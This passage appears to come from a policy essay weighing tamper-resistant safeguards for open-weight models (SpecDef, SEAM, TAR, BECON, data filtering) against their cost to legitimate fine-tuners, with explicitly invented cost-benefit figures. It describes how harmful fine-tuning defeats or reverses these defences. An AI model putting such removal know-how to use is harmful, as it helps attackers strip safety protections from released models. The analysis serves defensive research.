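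*h*(*t*₁) ≈ *g*(*t*₂), with |*t*₁ − *t*₂| ≤ *ε*

The protected model must reach about the same score in about the same number of steps. The paper marks this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But such a model would lack much of what makes open weights useful. People could still run it privately and inspect it, but they could not teach it a language or a company's procedures.

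Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a safeguard of this kind called SpecDef, which rescales parts of the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but ordinary training breaks the model. Scores on standard tests changed by a point or less. With strong settings, a protected 8-billion-parameter model broke down within about ten steps of fine-tuning. Protecting ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. SpecDef therefore places almost no burden on the developer, but it blocks harmless training along with harmful training, as its designers acknowledge.

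Someone with enough skill can undo SpecDef, but doing so makes the model larger and slower to train, for an honest company as much as for an attacker. In a test on a small model, protecting every layer more than doubled its size, from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Reversing the protection then made the model roughly four to ten times larger again, depending on the setting. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

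*Immunization* predicts strong social pressure to undo any defence that prevents harmless training. That pressure also matters for security, because honest users have no reason to keep a break private. Suppose the stronger safeguard in the earlier invented example also blocked all harmless fine-tuning, and 10,000 users a year tried to remove it, each with a hobbyist's chance of success. If half of those who succeeded shared the result, they would add one published break a year, as many as the ten expert attempts produce in that example.

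Even a well-designed safeguard cannot keep a model trainable for every legitimate task. A vaccine laboratory may fine-tune on the same papers as someone planning a weapon. Because the training data doesn't reveal the purpose, a safeguard that stops the attacker will also stop the laboratory.

Moderators could run into a similar problem with SEAM, a defence designed to ruin a model when someone trains it on harmful material. SEAM adjusts the model's weights so that changes which improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that the model remains useful and trainable for legitimate purposes, but the tests used tasks such as classifying film reviews and news stories, which are very unlike the harmful material. A moderation team that trained the model on abusive messages might destroy it by accident. This is a guess,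 but SEAM's harmful examples cover 14 categories of harm, and a moderation team's files would probably resemble them.

### Losses from defences added after training

TAR, which simulates attacks during training, has caused some of the clearest damage to models' general abilities. In 2024 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that the biology version cut a general-knowledge score from 67% to 55%. The chemistry version lost 10 points and the computer security version lost 12. These scores excluded subjects related to the blocked one, so they don't measure how much a biologist would lose.

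Newer, independent results look worse. *TamperBench* reports that an undefended Llama model scored about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, a harder general test, while the TAR-defended version released by TAR's designers scored about 0.18. About 8 of the 27 percentage points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered Llama models' scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is about what guessing would achieve, since most questions offer ten options.

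Better settings can reduce the damage. When two defences in the benchmark were tuned against a deliberately weak attack, the protected models lost less ability than with default settings in five of six cases. One Llama model lost 8 points instead of 14, which is still a lot for a startup that chose the model for its ability.

The most recent figures are milder. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tested a defence called BECON on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If *L*(*θ*) is the model's error on harmful data, one small training step of size *ρ* in the best direction reduces the error by about

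*ρ* · ‖∇*L*(*θ*)‖

where ‖∇*L*(*θ*)‖ is how steeply the error falls. BECON makes that slope shallow for harmful data, so the attacker's first steps achieve little, and tries to leave other training alone.

| Test | Unprotected | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| School science | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Completing everyday descriptions | 59.0% | 55.3% |
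| Judging film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Sorting news stories, after fine-tuning | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.2% | 16.0% |

*Immunization* recommends testing trainability on tasks that models do badly at without further training. Mathematics comes closest to that here, and the protected model lost about an eighth of its score. But whether BECON caused a loss depends on which model it is compared with. Elsewhere in the paper, a Llama model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.2% after fine-tuning on the mathematics data. Teaching the model to refuse may therefore have lowered the score more than BECON did.

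BECON's protection also weakened as fine-tuning continued. After five passes through the harmful data, 1% of the BECON model's answers to malicious requests were harmful, compared with 43% for TAR. After 50 passes, 50% of the BECON model's answers were harmful.

Some of these defences may help honest fine-tuners by keeping them from accidentally weakening a model's refusals. In *TamperBench*, an undefended Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 for one with a defence called CRL. CRL did not lower the model's general score, but it also did not change the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks.

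### What filtering removes

Filtering is cheap for the developer if it works the first time. O'Brien and colleagues finished their filtering run in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. At the $3 to $6 per processor-hour used earlier for the newer H200, that would cost about $9,000 to $17,000. A mistake could cost far more. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

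The loss of harmless text to a filter is harder to measure. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. A news report about a hospital outbreak could easily contain two. The milder filter added a second check in the last stage of training, where a small model classified the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. In that stage, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents and the list and second check together removed 5.0%, so the second check restored about 47% of the documents the list had flagged.

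The team deliberately over-filtered to avoid missing dangerous documents. Their result for unrelated subjects is weak evidence about neighbouring ones, such as infectious disease or vaccine design, where the discarded text would have been most useful. A vaccine laboratory could restore some of the lost knowledge by fine-tuning, but the better the filter resists tampering, the more training that will take.

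Filtering may also harm speakers of small languages. Casper and colleagues list the many languages in web text as one reason filtering goes wrong. A word list in English will miss dangerous text in Swahili, and a classifier that handles Swahili poorly may delete harmless text that Swahili speakers need.

Filtering training data is less suited to hacking than to biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a filter can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. When Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, it probably made the model somewhat less useful to defenders too, even though most of the model's hacking ability survived.

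### Whether a higher design target costs more

Among defences added after training, those that protect more have tended to damage the model more. CRL left general ability intact but helped only against accidents. In a 2024 comparison by TAR's designers, four simpler defences for biology each lowered general-knowledge scores by about two points and mostly failed under attack. TAR lowered them by 12 points and, in those tests at least, mostly held. Casper and colleagues also find that methods which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce general knowledge and fluency. But CTRL and T-Vaccine showed that a defence can damage a model without protecting it.

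Filtering is an exception to this pattern, because it resisted fine-tuning for longer than these defences while burdening most users less. Rosati and colleagues did bring O'Brien's strictly filtered model above 60% on the test of weapons-related biology in about 126 steps, when it had previously withstood 10,000. But the unfiltered model had scored only about 50%, so the training may have taught the style of the test as well as the subject.

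Filtering papers out of the training data would also harm legitimate users more if the developer wanted to stop skilled groups. Such groups can supply the missing papers themselves, so the developer would have to weaken the model's reasoning about biology as well, which would make the model less useful to every doctor and medical researcher who used it.

### A worked comparison

Legitimate use can be added to the earlier invented figures for extortion and epidemics, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 50,000 people and companies fine-tune the model and each gains $4,000 a year from doing so, for a total of $200 million a year. A weak safeguard prevents 60% of the harm by casual users and 10% by hobbyists, and costs legitimate users 2% of their gains. A strong safeguard prevents 90% of the harm by casual users, 80% by hobbyists and 10% by skilled groups, but costs legitimate users 25%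 of their gains.

| Yearly effect | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion prevented | $12.2 million | $20.1 million |
| Expected epidemic harm prevented | $0.7 million | $51.7 million |
| Legitimate use lost | $4 million | $50 million |
| Net benefit | $8.9 million | $21.8 million |

The strong safeguard is the better choice only because the calculation includes an epidemic. For a model that could help with extortion but not with biology, the strong safeguard would have a net cost of $29.9 million a year, while the weak one would still have a net benefit of $8.2 million.

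The result also depends on the 10% for skilled groups. If the strong safeguard prevents a share *s* of their harm, its net benefit in millions of dollars is

21.3 + 505*s* − 50

This exceeds the weak safeguard's $8.9 million only if *s* is above about 7.4%, and there is little evidence that any current safeguard can reach that level. Reducing the burden on legitimate users may be more realistic. If the strong safeguard cost them 5% instead of 25%, it would be worth $11.3 million even if it stopped no skilled group.

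### Serving specialists separately

If only a few fine-tuners need the dangerous subject, the developer can protect the public model and could, for example, give those few vetted access to an unrestricted version. Researchers already restrict some data similarly. People must apply for access to the biology papers from which O'Brien and colleagues built their word list.

If vetted users receive the weights, the risk of a leak grows with their number. When each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

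1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q*, each laboratory's annual chance of leaking its copy, were 0.2% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak each year would be about 10% with 50 laboratories and 63% with 500. A leaked copy would also be more dangerous than a filtered model that a hobbyist had retrained, because the knowledge would never have been removed from it.

The developer could instead keep the unrestricted weights on its own servers and let vetted users fine-tune them there. But a hospital might then have to send patient data to the developer, and an academic would need the developer's approval. The Cambridge student Hall quoted had found such schemes hard to get into.

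Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises. One is to split a model between the user's computer and the developer's, but communication between the two parts slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the developer's part. Another is to release the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

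Separate specialist models would work well in some fields. A developer could release a general model without virology to everyone and a smaller biology model to vetted laboratories. Moderators could do much of their work with a model that only labels messages as threats or grooming, which would be of little use to an abuser because it writes nothing. Security teams are harder to serve this way, since judging whether a flaw is exploitable takes a model that combines programming, reasoning and knowledge of attacks. The developer would also have to build and maintain several models.

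Delaying the release affects everyone, including people whose work has nothing to do with the danger, but they eventually get a complete model they can fine-tune. The wait can be a serious drawback when models age quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two to three months after GLM-5.2. If it had held back every release for three months, its users would always have been about one model behind. A language community could probably tolerate that more easily than a startup whose rivals use the newest closed models.

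### When users leave

Lambert and Xu warn that restricting open models in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. They are discussing laws and don't estimate how many people would switch, but a safeguard that makes a model tedious to adapt could have the same effect. Something similar happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0, when people went back to version 1 and the number of non-sexual derivatives fell 81-fold.

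Substitute models reduce both the harm a safeguard prevents and the legitimate use lost to it. Suppose half the attackers the strong safeguard would stop, and half the legitimate users it would burden, can switch to an equally good unprotected model. The harm prevented falls to $35.9 million and the value of the legitimate use lost falls to $25 million, which halves the net benefit. But the developer still loses the users who leave, while most of the harm it prevents would have happened to other people. In a competitive market, it therefore has a reason to choose a weaker safeguard than this calculation supports.

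Companies and hobbyists make much of the software, and many of the guides and compressed copies, that let beginners run a model at home. If these users leave a protected model and do this work for an unprotected one, casual misusers will find the unprotected model easier to use too. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

Safeguards that burden everyone who fine-tunes, as TAR and SpecDef do, are the most likely to drive people away. A filter that removes only virology is much less likely to do so. A startup that uses a model to sort contracts, for example, would probably never notice that the model lacked knowledge of how to grow viruses.
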